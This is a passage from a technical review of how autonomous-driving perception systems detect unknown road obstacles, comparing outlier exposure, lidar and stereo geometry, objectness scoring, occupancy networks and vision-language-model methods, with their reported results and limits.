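### Gains on road images and the cost to known classes

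Outlier exposure can also make a network worse at classifying known objects. Li and colleagues trained two identical networks on CIFAR-10, adding stand-ins from 597 other categories for one of them. The stand-ins improved detection on most of six collections of unknown images, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. They also reduced accuracy on the known classes. The loss exceeded 10% on images of those classes under changed conditions, such as a different source, blur, fog or snow.

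The likely cause is that the network learned to give low confidence to a very wide range of images, which can include familiar objects in fog. This would be a bad trade-off for a car, because pedestrians in fog are far more common than mattresses on the road, and low confidence about pedestrians makes the network less safe in an ordinary situation.

On road images, the gains have been larger and the losses smaller. StreetHazards contains simulated street scenes with 250 unusual shapes, none of which appear among the ImageNet stand-ins. Bevandić's ordinary network detected these shapes with an AP of 7.3%, and the version with a separate "unknown" output reached 19.7%. Its mIoU on the known classes rose slightly, from 65.0% to 66.9%. On WildDash, a harder test of changed conditions, the same design lost 2.7 points of mIoU. The loss is in the same direction as Li and colleagues' result but much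 smaller, perhaps because the class output never trains on the stand-ins directly. They still affect it, because the two outputs share most of the network.

Stand-ins did not help in another test, in which Bevandić removed all images containing people from the training set so that people became the unknown objects. The ordinary network detected them with an AP of 12.4%, compared with 10.8% for the network trained with stand-ins. Most of the people were far away, and half of them covered less than about 0.14% of the image. The separate output works at a quarter of the image's resolution and often misses objects that small. The softmax score picks up their edges, along with every other edge in the scene.

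Bevandić multiplied the two scores because their errors differ, so a pixel stands out only if it scores high on both. Multiplying them requires no further training.

| Test set | AP, separate output alone | AP, product | FPR95, separate output alone | FPR95, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles (Lost and Found) | 36.9% | 39.7% | 20.0% | 16.4% |
| Simulated objects (StreetHazards) | 19.7% | 20.6% | 56.2% | 46.9% |
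| People as unknown objects | 10.8% | 24.0% | 33.2% | 13.7% |

The product of the two scores did better than either score alone on all three sets, and for people it roughly doubled the AP. But even at the best FPR95 in the table, the detector still flags about one normal pixel in seven, which is far too many for a car that brakes whenever something is flagged. These networks date from 2023 and classify pixel by pixel, so newer mask-based ones may start out with better results.

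## Finding obstacles without classifying them

A class-free obstacle detector can find a mattress whose colour matches the road, because it does not depend on how unfamiliar something looks. The oldest kind uses distance measurements and assumes that roads are nearly flat, so it needs no training data. Of two newer kinds that rely on learning, one scores how much an image region looks like an object of any class, and the other predicts which parts of the space around the car are occupied.

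### Measuring what rises above the road

Lidar measures distances directly, while a stereo camera derives them from two images taken side by side. A point at distance $Z$ shifts between the two images by $d=fB/Z$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the distance between the cameras. Either sensor produces a set of 3D points, and the detector picks out those too high to belong to the road.

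Bogdoll, Eisen and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal Detection of Unknown Objects on Roads for Autonomous Driving*, built a lidar version and ran it on recordings from Waymo's cars. It finds obstacles in four steps:

1. A segmentation network marks the road in the camera image, and the system transfers these marks to the lidar points.
2. The system fits a plane to the road points with RANSAC, a method that tries many planes through small random samples and keeps the one that most points agree with. Points more than 0.5 m from the plane lose their road label.
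3. It draws an outline around the remaining road points and keeps the non-road points that lie above the outlined area.
4. It groups neighbouring points up to 1 m apart and discards groups of fewer than 30 points.

The system treats each remaining group as an obstacle without assigning it a class. A lidar detector for known classes and an image classifier then remove the obstacles they recognize. Waymo's recordings have no labels for unknown objects, so the researchers could show only examples. The system found a dumpster on the road, but it also split an overhanging tree into several obstacles and merged a row of cones with a fence.

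This design can miss low objects. If the network in step 1 labels a flat mattress as road, the 0.5 m tolerance in step 2 leaves the label in place, and the obstacle detector misses the mattress because of a closed-set model's mistake. A tighter tolerance would need a more accurate plane. A plane tilted 0.2° too much is off by 17 cm at 50 m and 35 cm at 100 m, and real roads also dip and bend. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) describes ground removal as sensitive to its settings and prone to missing smaller objects.

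*Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) tests small patches of a stereo image separately instead of fitting one surface to the whole road. For each patch in the left image, the method fits one plane within 25° of level and another within 45° of upright, choosing each to best predict how the patch should look in the right image. If the upright plane's prediction is better by a set margin, the method flags an obstacle. It makes no decision on patches with too little texture.

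With cameras 21 cm apart, this method detected objects 5 cm high at 20 m, where they are less than six pixels tall. Over the whole test set, the best versions covered about 40% of the obstacle area at an average of three false detections per frame. Small and large obstacles counted equally in the coverage figure. An older method that depends on a model of the whole road did much worse on irregular roads. Every method missed a low piece of square timber. The researchers did not score objects under 5 cm, which they considered harmless. A follow-up, *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), combined the geometric test with a learned detector.

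Stereo loses precision quickly with distance. With these cameras, a matching error of a quarter of a pixel changes the measured distance by 0.2 m at 20 m, 1.3 m at 50 m and 5.2 m at 100 m. Placing the cameras closer together makes this worse. *Depth and Image Fusion for Road Obstacle Detection Using Stereo Camera* (2025) gives a range of only 10–15 m for off-the-shelf stereo cameras, whose spacing the researchers could not change.

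### How many lidar returns a small object gives

Lidar keeps its precision at long range, but its beams spread apart. If neighbouring beams differ by an angle $\delta$ (in radians) both vertically and horizontally, they are $R\delta$ apart at distance $R$. An upright surface of height $h$ and width $w$ then reflects about

$$N\approx\frac{h\,w}{(R\,\delta)^2}$$

beams per sweep. For a box 20 cm high and 20 cm wide, this gives:

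| Beam spacing | Returns at 50 m | Returns at 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05° | 21 | 5.3 |
| 0.1° | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.2° | 1.3 | 0.3 |

At 0.1°, the beams are 8.7 cm apart at 50 m and 17.5 cm apart at 100 m. The value 0.3 means the box reflects a beam in roughly one sweep out of three. These figures are optimistic because dark surfaces may return too little light to be detected. A detector also loses half of the returns if it ignores everything less than 10 cm above the road to allow for errors in the estimated road plane.

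A lidar gets a quarter as many returns from an object when the object is twice as far away. Measurements from a 128-beam roadside lidar in *MR-LiDAR* (2026) fit this pattern. A bicycle at about 20 m gave as many points as a car at about 40 m, as expected if the bicycle intercepts a quarter as many beams as the car would at the same distance.

Researchers commonly treat about five points as the minimum for a usable object. *RESOLVE* (2026), another roadside dataset, counts a labelled bounding box as valid only if it contains at least five points, and Nekrasov and colleagues score only objects with more than five. With beams 0.1° apart, the 20 cm box barely reaches this minimum at 50 m. It would have to be within about 21 m to give the 30 points that Bogdoll and colleagues require. A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 75 m to stop, not counting any delay before it brakes.

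Larger objects are much easier to detect. At 100 m and the same spacing, an overturned lorry 12 m long and 2.5 m high would return nearly a thousand points, whatever side it lies on. A mattress lying flat, 2 m wide and 25 cm thick, would return about 16 points, in one or two rows just above the road.

Combining several sweeps adds points, and some newer lidars also measure each point's speed. *AevaScenes* (2026) tested speed measurements on vehicles 200–400 m away with only 5–10 points each. They raised average precision by 26–33 percentage points when the detector used one sweep, and by 6–7 percentage points when it used five. These tests covered vehicles, a known class. Speed should also help detect a running horse, but it can't distinguish a mattress lying still from the road around it, because both have the same speed.

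### Learning what objects have in common

Objectness is a learned score for how likely a region is to contain a whole object of any class. It needs only a camera image, although the score depends on the objects in the training data. Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues (2024), in *UNCOVER*, added two outputs to YOLOX, a fast standard detector. One is an "unknown" class, which learns from stand-in objects in everyday photo collections. The other is an occupancy score for each predicted box, which has nothing to do with maps of filled space. The network learns to predict the share of the box that labelled objects cover:

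$$t=\frac{|b\cap(g_1\cup\dots\cup g_n)|}{|b|}$$

Here $b$ is the predicted box, $g_1$ to $g_n$ are the labelled boxes of all classes, and the bars denote area. Other methods measure objectness by intersection over union (IoU), which is high only when a box closely fits one object. Suppose a predicted box of 10,000 pixels overlaps the boxes of two cars by 4,000 pixels each. The cars' boxes are 20,000 pixels each and do not overlap each other. The predicted box's IoU with either car is $4{,}000/26{,}000=0.15$, but its occupancy score should be 0.8. The network can therefore learn that a region contains objects even where it cannot outline them well, as often happens with unfamiliar things.

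UNCOVER first keeps the boxes that pass YOLOX's usual confidence threshold. It then recovers rejected boxes with an occupancy score of at least 0.01 and labels them unknown. The table compares this score with two alternatives on the same detector, which was trained on Cityscapes and on stand-ins from LVIS, a photo collection with many object categories. It shows recall for unknown objects with at most 100 unknown boxes per image.

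| Objectness score | Cityscapes (bins, bags and similar) | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | *SegmentMeIfYouCan* obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX's own score | 13.2% | 48.6% | 75.6% |
| IoU | 11.7% | 52.5% | 73.3% |
| Occupancy score | 15.7% | 58.6% | 77.8% |

The percentages in the last column are consistent with a test set of only 45 objects, so the lead over IoU amounts to two objects. The gain on Lost and Found is more convincing. UNCOVER processed 26 images per second, while two anomaly segmentation networks in the same comparison each processed about three. Recall on Cityscapes was poor because many of its unknown objects are small and partly hidden.

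Without the "unknown" class, recall on Lost and Found fell from 58.6% to 48.1%, but the false positive rate on the road fell from 12.6 to 0.8 per thousand. Schmarje and colleagues attribute the drop in false positives to fewer detections overall. Even so, the version without the class might work better for emergency braking.

Objectness alone also flags shadows and road markings. UNCOVER's optional depth filter removes some of them. Distance changes steadily from one image row to the next on a flat road, but hardly at all on an upright surface. The filter smooths a depth map, measures the vertical change in depth at each pixel, and keeps a box if at least 30% of its pixels show little change. Far from the car, the changes are too small to measure, so the filter keeps every box there.

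Across six detectors and two datasets, the filter reduced false positives by an average of 18.4% and raised recall by 4.1%, both relative to the starting values. Recall can rise because rejecting boxes makes room for others among the 100. More than half of the recall gain comes from one entry whose starting value conflicts with the paper's other tables, so the true gain is probably nearer 2%. The filter needs good depth data. On Lost and Found, stereo depth removed about a quarter of UNCOVER's false positives without lowering recall. Depth estimated from a single image apparently removed none and lowered recall by nine percentage points. This reading assumes that two column headings in the appendix are swapped, since they conflict with the main results.

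*Beyond Known Objects* takes a cheaper approach. Its method, NAN-SPOT, leaves a standard detector unchanged and reads objectness from the detector's last hidden layer. For each candidate box, this layer outputs a vector $z$, from which the method computes the "negative-aware norm":

$$\text{NAN}(z)=\frac{\sum_i|z_i|}{\text{number of } z_i>0}$$

The values $(3,0,0,1)$ and $(1,1,1,1)$ have the same sum, but the first has a norm of 2 and the second a norm of 1. A high norm means that a few neurons respond strongly. The norm tends to be higher for objects than for background, even when the object's class is unknown, but it is also high for tiny fragments and for boxes along the image border. A small classifier therefore combines the norm with the detector's highest class confidence, the box's size and its distance from the image edges. Boxes with high confidence keep their known class, boxes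 with low confidence but high objectness become unknown objects, and the rest count as background.

The researchers trained the small classifier on about 400 photographs with labelled known and unknown objects, then tested it on 890 everyday photographs containing 1,853 labelled unknown objects. The training times exclude the time spent training the original detector, which NAN-SPOT reuses.

| Method | Recall for unknown objects | Unknown objects given a known class | Training time (GPU hours) |
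|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 13.5% | 3,755 | 323 |
| PROB | 37.6% | 1,855 | 140 |
| HYP-OW | 37.5% | 881 | 142 |
| NAN-SPOT | 39.2% | 308 | 0.02 |

(The third column can exceed the number of objects, presumably because several boxes can cover one object.)

NAN-SPOT's main advantages are that it trains quickly and mistakes fewer unknown objects for known ones. Its lead in recall is small, and the norm contributes little to it. Recall was still 37.4% without the norm but fell to 34.7% without the class confidence. These recall figures are averages over stricter overlap requirements than UNCOVER's, so the two sets of results are not comparable. For driving images, the researchers showed only examples, in which the method marked road barriers as unknown objects.

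Both methods can miss shapes unlike those they learned from. When Schmarje and colleagues trained PROB and OW-DETR on Cityscapes alone, which has eight object classes, each found only 6.7% of the objects in the obstacle track. Replacing UNCOVER's stand-ins from COCO, which has 80 categories, with more varied ones from LVIS raised its recall on Lost and Found from 49.7% to 58.6%, but it found two fewer objects on the obstacle track. NAN-SPOT can score only the boxes that its detector proposes, and because that detector learned from COCO's categories, it may never propose a box for a tangle of wire or a long plank.

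### Predicting which space is filled

Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and predicts whether each is filled, without needing to put a box around any object. Roboticists built similar maps from sonar in the 1980s, but the classical method needs a range sensor and assumes that nothing moves. Newer networks can work from camera images alone. *A Survey on Occupancy Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2024) credits Tesla's occupancy network with starting the trend in driving.

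Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Occ3D*, generated voxel labels from lidar because people cannot label voxels directly from images. They merged points from many sweeps, handling moving objects separately, and filled the remaining gaps by reconstructing surfaces. They then traced the sensor's rays and marked each voxel as occupied if it reflected a ray, free if a ray passed through it, and unobserved otherwise. Occupied voxels also get a class, with "general object" for anything outside the listed classes. The network learns to predict this grid from images taken by cameras all around the car.

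The best camera network in the 2023 tests reached an IoU of 28% for vehicles and 6% for general objects on Waymo's data. On nuScenes, another driving dataset, it reached 42% for cars and 8% for "others". A network can score low on general objects even when it detects them, because it may assign them to the wrong class. Suppose a mattress fills ten voxels, and the network marks eight as occupied but labels six of those "barrier". The IoU for general objects is then 20%, while an IoU that ignored classes would be 80%. Only the second figure is relevant to a planner that avoids all occupied space.

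The "general object" label marks an object's class as unknown for the planner, but like any extra "unknown" class, it depends on its training examples, such as litter bins. A model that predicts only whether space is "filled" or "free" doesn't need this label, but it still has to learn from examples what filled space looks like in an image.

Voxel size sets another limit. The networks in these tests used voxels 40 cm on a side and covered 40 m in each direction, a distance a car on a motorway travels in about 1.3 seconds. A flat mattress is lower than one voxel, so the grid cannot distinguish it from the road by height. Halving the side length would multiply the number of voxels by eight, from 640,000 to about 5 million.

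Errors in the labels also affect what the network learns. *Rebenchmarking Unsupervised Monocular 3D Occupancy Prediction* (2026) describes several datasets that merge lidar sweeps in this way. An object that the lidar misses will usually be missing from such labels too. A moving object needs labelled boxes so that its points can be lined up between sweeps. Tian and colleagues note that running animals may not have these boxes, which blurs their shape. A loose horse could therefore appear in the training labels as a smear along its path.

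More recent work adds detail to the grid. *PanoBench* (2026) provides labels that separate individual objects in simulated and real scenes. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) gives each voxel a novelty score, but voxels that the network predicts to be empty get the lowest possible score, so the method can't flag an object that the network mistakes for empty space.

### What companies say about general obstacles

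Aurora, a developer of self-driving lorries, has published one of the clearest descriptions of general obstacle detection in a commercial system. According to Aurora (2021), its software first matches as much of the sensor data as it can to known objects, static scenery, sensor artefacts and known obscurants such as exhaust. It groups the remaining data into generic objects, tracks those that move and predicts their paths. In a company video, a box falls from a pickup truck, the software tags it as a generic object, and the vehicle stops. The video shows one success, but Aurora gives no figures for how often the system misses objects or brakes unnecessarily.

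Zoox, a robotaxi company, uses a separate collision avoidance system alongside its main driving software. A job notice for the system's team, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, describes how it combines geometric algorithms and deep learning to look for obstacles along the intended path. In another notice, Zoox seeks engineers for its next generation of occupancy networks, partly to handle rare obstacles. These notices are good evidence of what Zoox is building, but not of how well it works.

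Range claims are easier to examine. Waymo (2020) stated that its lidar let its lorries spot road debris "hundreds of meters ahead". By the formula above, five returns from a 20 cm box at 200 m would need beams about 0.026° apart, while beams 0.07° apart would be enough for debris 1 m wide and 30 cm high. Waymo did not say how large the debris was, and the claim is much easier to meet for large debris. Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) describes detecting dark hazards hundreds of metres ahead as a requirement for motorway driving. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Nuro found "significant improvements" in long-distance detection of debris and animals with its new sensors.

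Companies also combine sensors, so the limits of one method do not necessarily apply to the whole car. Waymo (2026) describes lidar and radar as a backup when a camera's view is limited. But a backup helps only if it can detect the object, and some hazards are difficult for all of these sensors to detect.

### Hazards that do not stand up, and harmless things that do

A hole lies below the road plane, so a detector that looks for raised points misses it. Looking for points below the plane helps only at close range. If a lidar is 2 m above the road and a 1 m long pothole is 30 m away, a beam that just clears the near edge drops only 7 cm before it hits the far wall. The lidar can measure only the top 7 cm of that wall, however deep the pothole is.

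Water on a road has no raised shape to detect. When a laser beam hits smooth water at a shallow angle, most of the light reflects away from the car, which leaves a gap in the lidar points. An occupancy map would mark the area as unobserved, but a dark or distant stretch of dry road can leave a similar gap. UNCOVER's depth filter, like the depth check that Varghese and colleagues used, would probably discard a flooded lane.

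Thin objects rise above the road but can fall between measurements. If a lidar's rows of beams are 0.1° apart, a level chain 2 cm thick at 50 m would fall between two rows in roughly three sweeps out of four. Stereo cameras have to match points between two images that differ by a sideways shift, which is difficult for a level chain because each part looks much like the next. In an occupancy grid with 40 cm voxels, the chain fills only a small part of each voxel it crosses.

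Steam, leaves and plastic bags cause false alarms because they reflect light and rise above the road but rarely endanger the car. Bogdoll and colleagues' lidar stage flagged smoke that was not visible in the camera image, and their image classifier then rejected the detection. A Zoox patent listed by Justia describes a learned model that identifies false lidar or radar detections caused by dust, steam, smoke or rain. Aurora treats exhaust as a known category for the same reason. Developers thus make generic detectors usable by adding specific models of harmless things. However, a model that filters out steam might also filter out a person standing in it.

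A bag is harder to filter out than steam because it is a real object with a surface. An empty paper bag and a concrete block of the same size and shape can produce the same points, objectness score and filled voxels. Geometry does not reveal weight or hardness, so the perception system still needs some information about what the object is.

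## Describing unknown objects with vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) can provide some information that geometry doesn't, such as whether an object is probably a paper bag or a concrete block. It learns from images paired with text, mostly from the web, so it may recognise a mattress even if no engineer has prepared a mattress model. This makes the distinction between specific models and generic detectors less clear.

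CLIP, the VLM behind many of the methods below, learned from 400 million such pairs. One network turns an image into a vector, another does the same for text, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs similar. To classify an image with vector $e$, CLIP compares it with the vectors $t_1,\dots,t_N$ of phrases such as "a photo of a horse":

$$p_k=\frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}},\qquad s_k=\cos(e,t_k)$$

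The constant $\tau$ is about 0.01, so small differences in similarity produce large differences in the shares. If "horse" has a similarity of 0.27 and "cow" 0.24, and these are the only two phrases, "horse" gets 95%. As with any softmax, the shares only rank the supplied phrases.

### Detecting objects from a list written at run time

An open-vocabulary detector applies this comparison to regions of an image. It proposes boxes, computes a vector for each one and matches it with a list of names. An engineer can add horses by typing the word into the list, without collecting examples or retraining the detector.

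Open-vocabulary detectors still work from a list of names. Schmarje and colleagues prompted two of them with about 50 phrases for unknown road objects, and concede that no such list can be exhaustive. Their list includes "puddle", "spilled cargo" and "helicopter" but not "mattress". The phrase "road obstacle" might still match a mattress, but *Vague2Detect* (2026) describes vague prompts as an unsolved problem for these detectors, which are designed for explicit names or close synonyms.

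Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested six VLM classifiers on 50,000 photographs, first with all 1,000 class names and then with each photograph's correct name removed. A classifier should reject every photograph in the second run. Their figures imply that a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers from the first run also accepted between 53% and 69% of the photographs in the second, depending on the model. A car that relies on such a model could confidently classify a mattress as a barrier if "mattress" is missing from the list of class names.

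When Miller and colleagues added more and more nouns to the list of possible labels, the classifiers got worse at both naming known objects and rejecting unknown ones. Nonsense words such as "braxl" worked better as decoys. With 2,500 of them, the ImageBind model gave a real class name to only 46% of the photographs whose correct name was missing from the list, but its accuracy on the ordinary test fell from 77% to 68%.

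These classifiers are several years old, but the problem persists. *OOVDet* (Su, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports that open-vocabulary detectors often give an unlisted object the name of a similar listed one with high confidence. Its method resembles outlier exposure, but makes some of the stand-ins from text. Su, Huang and Chen fit a bell-shaped distribution to the phrase vectors of each listed class, sample vectors from its sparse edges, and use these to represent an extra "out-of-vocabulary" class. They also train this class on the image regions the detector is least certain about. Recall for unlisted objects rose by 4.8–8.7% over earlier methods, depending on the test set. Like other stand-ins, these may not help with a horse and rider if "cyclist" is on the list.

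The choice of words also matters when the object is on the list. In *LexiDet-OVD*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) tested four detectors with equivalent phrases, such as "bicycle", "bike" and "a photo of a bicycle". In one photograph, a detector drew the same box around a person for both "person" and "human", with scores of 0.199 and 0.087. At a threshold of 0.10, it would detect the person when given the word "person" but not "human". The table shows average precision on everyday photographs from COCO, averaged over 30 classes.

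| Detector | Worst phrase | Average phrase | Best phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 60.4% | 75.2% | 83.8% |
| OWL-ViT | 47.9% | 62.6% | 67.7% |
| OWLv2 | 74.8% | 78.7% | 80.2% |
| YOLO-World-v2 | 72.3% | 75.8% | 78.9% |

OWLv2 is fairly insensitive to wording, but for Grounding DINO some of the largest gaps between wordings were for traffic lights, cars and people. Combining the results of several phrases helped the less stable detectors, but each phrase requires a separate run of the detector.

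OWLv2's average precision fell from 79% to 30% when Thakur and Singhal used broad words such as "vehicle" to look for bicycles. They warn against reading this as a failure, because their scoring counted a correctly detected bus as an error. The result therefore does not show whether "animal" would find a loose horse as reliably as "horse" would.

A detector can also miss an object whose name is on the list. *Open-vocabulary Object Detection via Vision and Language Knowledge Distillation* (2021), which introduced one of the first open-vocabulary detectors, reports that the detector's most common failure on new classes was missing objects. It misnamed them less often, as when it labelled half a waffle iron a calculator. *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection* (2025) links similar misses to the bias of learned objectness towards known classes, and suggests using the hierarchies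 of meaning in VLMs to sort unknown objects into coarse groups. Labelling a loose horse "large animal" would be nearly as useful as labelling it "horse".

### Checking regions that another detector proposed

Engineers can avoid some of these misses by using a generic detector to find the object and the VLM only to examine it. *Identifying the Unknown* (2026) does this for a robot that handles objects. An anomaly detector finds the region, and a second model names the object there without a list of prompts. The "prompt-free" mode of the YOLOE detector, by contrast, still takes its labels from 4,585 built-in tags.

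In driving research, the VLM more often serves to reject false alarms. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* describes a method that works in four steps and requires no retraining:

1. A segmentation network marks the road, and the method fills in the outline of the marked area.
2. Any gap inside the outline, where the network did not see road, becomes a candidate.
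3. CLIP compares an image crop of each candidate with 19 phrases, one for each Cityscapes class, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road".
4. If one of these phrases gets a share above 0.8, the method dismisses the candidate as a known object. Otherwise it gives the candidate an anomaly score of 0.99.

The method can also use a few vague phrases, such as "an unexpected object on the road". Suppose a crop of a mattress has a similarity of 0.25 to the phrase for "wall" and 0.20 to each of the other 18 phrases. "Wall" gets a share of 0.89, so the method does not flag the mattress. Adding a vague phrase with a similarity of 0.24 reduces the share of "wall" to 0.67, and the method flags the mattress even though "wall" is still the best match.

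On the real obstacles of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the segmentation-based detector that the method builds on had an AP of 17%. The method raised this to 67%, and the vague phrases raised it further to 75%. On the other four test sets, the vague phrases changed AP by less than half a percentage point. The experiments do not separate the effect of CLIP's check from that of looking for gaps in the road, so most of the gain may have come from looking for gaps.

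The check can also remove a real hazard. For example, CLIP may well match an overturned lorry to "truck" with a share above 0.8, and the method would then discard it as normal traffic.

He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, use language to reduce false alarms on sky and vegetation. Instead of checking separate regions, they train a segmentation network so that its features match CLIP's text vectors for the known classes. The anomaly score combines three measures of how well class $k$ fits:

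$$S=1-\max_k\left(0.7\,S_{\text{conf}}^{(k)}+0.2\,S_{\text{text}}^{(k)}+0.1\,S_{\text{img}}^{(k)}\right)$$

$S_{\text{conf}}$ is the segmentation network's confidence, $S_{\text{text}}$ is the similarity between the pixel's features and the class's text vector, and $S_{\text{img}}$ is the similarity between the whole image and that vector. If the network has a confidence of only 0.4 in its best class for both an oddly coloured cloud and a cow, both score 0.6 on confidence alone. Suppose the whole-image similarity is 0.3 for both, but the cloud's features match "sky" with a similarity of 0.9 and the cow's best match is 0.2. The cloud's score then drops to 0.51 and the cow's rises to 0.65.

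On the anomaly track of *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, which covers the whole image, FPR95 fell from 14.6% for Mask2Anomaly to 3.5%. On the obstacle track, FPR95 rose from 0.2% to 0.6% and AP fell by about two points. These results fit the method's purpose of suppressing sky and vegetation, since the obstacle track scores only the road, where neither appears.

Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, object that VLMs have no explicit model of where things belong. A traffic cone has the same name at the roadside, where it is harmless, as in the lane, where it is a hazard. They trained a segmentation network, without any language model, on more than 6,000 images in which they had moved ordinary roadside objects from Cityscapes onto the road. It reached an AP of 96.6% and an FPR95 of 2.5% on the anomaly track, slightly better than He and colleagues on both. A method can therefore score highly at finding anomalies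 without language, and the main advantage of language may be in helping to describe them.

### Judging a whole scene

Some hazards consist entirely of familiar objects. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a lorry carrying traffic lights and police cars standing diagonally across the road. It defines a scene as anomalous if the relation between at least two of its objects does not fit normal traffic. A detector that scores objects one at a time does not assess these relations, so it can miss the anomaly.

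The SAVANT system first asks a VLM to describe four aspects of an image separately: the street, the infrastructure (such as signs and barriers), the movable objects and the environment (such as weather and light). It then gives the VLM the image again with the four descriptions, and asks whether the scene is normal or anomalous and why. For comparison, the researchers also asked VLMs a single question, "Is this traffic scene anomalous?" The test images came from real driving, and half of them were anomalous.

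| Model and method | Recall | Accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, single question | 62% | 73% | 2.6 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, SAVANT with tuned prompts | 90% | 88% | 17.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, single question | 48% | 55% | 1.7 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, fine-tuned, single question | 91% | 94% | 0.08 s |

Describing the scene first helped the large model a lot. It helped the small Qwen model much less, so the researchers fine-tuned that model on labelled images instead. The fine-tuned model did better than Gemini without writing any descriptions. Part of its lead may come from learning how the labellers defined an anomaly. Gemini had proposed labels for the whole image collection, two people had corrected about 5,000 of them, and both the fine-tuning and test images came from this corrected set. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better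 on the single question.

An accuracy of 94% is less impressive on the road, where anomalies are rare. Half of the test images were anomalous, and the fine-tuned model's recall and accuracy imply that it flagged about 3% of the normal ones. At those rates, if one frame in a thousand were anomalous, only about 3% of its warnings would be correct. The false warnings would come in clusters because successive frames look alike, but there would still be too many for a car to brake each time.

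SAVANT covers events that object detectors handle badly, including the overturned lorry and, in principle, the flooded lane. But its final answer applies to the whole image and does not mark where the problem is. It also processes only single images. Brusnicki and colleagues left out changes over time because VLMs had performed poorly on them in earlier experiments, so SAVANT would not help a car judge how long to wait behind a school bus.

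### Predicting how to treat each region

A planner can use the label "mattress" only if someone has already decided what the car should do about mattresses, and the label "unknown" is even less useful. *VOLA* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore predicts two properties for every pixel instead of naming objects. Drivability ranks how suitable a region is for driving, and vulnerability ranks how serious contact with it would be.

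| Rank | Drivability | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Current lane and its continuation | – |
| 5 | Lane the car may legally move into | – |
| 4 | Road in the same direction that the car cannot legally reach from its lane | People, cyclists and animals |
| 3 | Road closed by a red light | Cars, lorries and buses |
| 2 | Ground beside the road, for emergencies | Walls and buildings |
| 1 | Oncoming lane | Light obstacles and roadside structures |
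| 0 | Nowhere to drive, including any occupied space | Nothing to hit |

A mattress should get drivability 0 and vulnerability 1, and a loose horse should get drivability 0 and vulnerability 4. The planner can then treat them differently without needing a name for either object.

VOLA uses Qwen3.5-4B, a VLM with about four billion parameters, without generating text. The model receives a short text prompt about drivability and vulnerability, followed by the image. It divides the image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and represents each square by one vector, called an image token. As the tokens pass through the model's 32 layers, they gain information from the text and from other parts of the image, but each still corresponds to the same square. VOLA takes the tokens after layer 19, which gave the best results in tests of layers 13 to 20, and arranges them in a grid.

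The grid is too coarse to show the edges of objects. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a flat mattress 100 m away is about 40 pixels wide and 5 pixels high, so it fills only a small part of one or two squares. A second network, the decoder, enlarges the grid in steps and adds detail from the original image. It then recalculates the ranks of the most uncertain pixels, most of which lie along edges. Finally, each pixel gets the rank with the highest score.

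The training labels come from the CARLA simulator because labels in real datasets lack the necessary detail. In Cityscapes, for example, "road" covers both the car's own lane and the oncoming one. CARLA provides the lane map, the state of the traffic lights and the class of every object. Zhang and colleagues used this information to compute the ranks for 3,752 training images. For comparison, they trained four ordinary segmentation networks on the same labels.

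The real test images came from the anomaly track of *SegmentMeIfYouCan* and show objects that were absent from the training labels, such as horses and excavators. All five models marked almost all of the anomaly pixels as undrivable, assigning drivability 0 to between 97.8% and 99.4% of them. VOLA reached 98.6%, below the best model's 99.4%. The models differed much more in vulnerability, for which the table shows the share of anomaly pixels given the correct rank.

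| Model | Light obstacles (rank 1) | Vehicles (rank 3) | People and animals (rank 4) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | 8.1% | 78.3% | 60.0% | 48.8% |
| Mask2Former | 20.5% | 90.0% | 20.4% | 43.6% |
| UperNet | 25.8% | 83.0% | 45.0% | 51.3% |
| SegFormer | 17.7% | 83.8% | 69.6% | 57.1% |
| VOLA | 38.3% | 92.3% | 77.5% | 69.4% |

On simulated unfamiliar objects from StreetHazards, VOLA averaged 67.2%, compared with 58.7% for the best of the other four. On ordinary Cityscapes scenes, VOLA was slightly better than all four on drivability and slightly worse than two of them on vulnerability, so its advantage is mostly on unfamiliar objects.

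Prompting alone did not produce usable maps. Zhang and colleagues prompted six existing segmentation models with descriptions of the ranks, without training them on the task. The best, LISA, reached a mean vulnerability recall of 53.9%, but it recognised only 69% of the anomaly pixels as not drivable. Drivability is harder to prompt for because it depends on lanes, traffic rules and lights as well as on the object.

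The drivability result is weaker than it looks, because the test doesn't count false alarms. It scores only the pixels of the unfamiliar objects, so a model that marked the entire image as not drivable would get 100%. The Cityscapes results are somewhat reassuring, since such a model would do badly there, but they don't show how often the models mark clear road around a real obstacle as not drivable. The mean vulnerability recall is harder to inflate, because a model that gave every pixel the same rank would get 100% in one column and zero in the others, for a mean of 33%.

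The test also does not involve driving a car. A wrong vulnerability rank could lead to needless hard braking or to a dangerous manoeuvre, and recall does not distinguish between these outcomes. This matters most for light obstacles, such as a mattress or a box, because VOLA gave the wrong rank to more than 60% of their pixels.

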